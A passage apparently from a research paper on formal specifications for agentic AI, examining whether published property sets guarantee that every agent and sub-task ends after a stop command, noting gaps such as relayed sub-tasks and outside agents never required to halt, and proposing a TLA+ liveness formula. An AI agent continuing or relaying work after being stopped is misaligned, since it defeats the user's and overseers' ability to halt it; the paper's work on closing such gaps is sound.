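Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, define 30 properties. Sixteen concern a host agent, which divides a user's request into sub-tasks and assigns them to other agents or tools. The other 14 concern the life of a single sub-task. None says that after a stop command everything must end, but a few come near it:

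| Property | What it requires | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| TL1 | Every created sub-task eventually ends as completed, in error or cancelled | A stop command, and a moment when all sub-tasks have ended |
| TL9 | A sub-task in error stays in error | New sub-tasks that continue the same work |
| TL11 | A cancelled sub-task stays cancelled | New sub-tasks that continue the same work |

TL1 has much the same form as A and also allows a relay of sub-tasks. If a request has a fixed, finite set of sub-tasks and none can restart, TL1 implies that at some moment they will all have ended. But TL9 and TL11 cover only errors and cancellations, and no property in the list makes completion permanent, although the model's transition rules may do so.

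"Cancelled" is also a state in the host agent's record of a sub-task. None of the 30 properties requires the outside agent that received the sub-task to stop working or end any processes it has started.

Another property, HP4, conflicts with cancellation. It requires that once the host agent has built a plan, it eventually invokes every sub-task in that plan. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a budget and a $1,000 investment, and the final sub-task is for a transaction agent to make the investment. If the user cancels while the data agent is still gathering prices, HP4 as written still requires the host to invoke the investment sub-task.

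Two more properties make the conflict worse. HP1 requires a response to every user prompt, and HP11 allows a response only after the host has invoked every sub-task. The host must therefore invoke the investment eventually, even if only to reply "cancelled". Adding "unless the user has cancelled" to HP4 and HP11 would remove the conflict. Allegrini and colleagues already allow cancellation in TL3, as one of the outcomes for a sub-task that has moved to a fallback.

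Xia and colleagues instead check that two agents never hold the same lock and that the system never reaches a state in which no agent can act. They also check that agents have released their locks when they finish, and that no messages remain in the channels when all agents have finished. This last condition resembles the requirement in termination detection that no message is pending, but it applies only if all the agents finish, so a system that runs forever satisfies it. The relay would also pass the deadlock check, because it always has a next step. The set of agents is fixed, so no agent can create another.

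They leave out termination deliberately. Some correct protocols contain loops that may run forever, such as a reviewer who keeps rejecting a draft, and a requirement that every run must end would reject these protocols. This is a good reason not to require termination in general, but it does not apply to termination after a stop:

```
stopped ⇝ (∀a ∈ Agents : pc[a] = "Done")
```

Here pc[a] records how far agent a has got in its protocol. The formula allows the reviewer to keep rejecting drafts as long as nobody presses stop. To satisfy it, the protocol needs a stop action, and each agent's loop needs an exit that it takes once stopped is true. The models by Xia and colleagues already include weak fairness for every agent, although their safety checks do not use it, so adding the stop action and the exits would let TLC check this formula.
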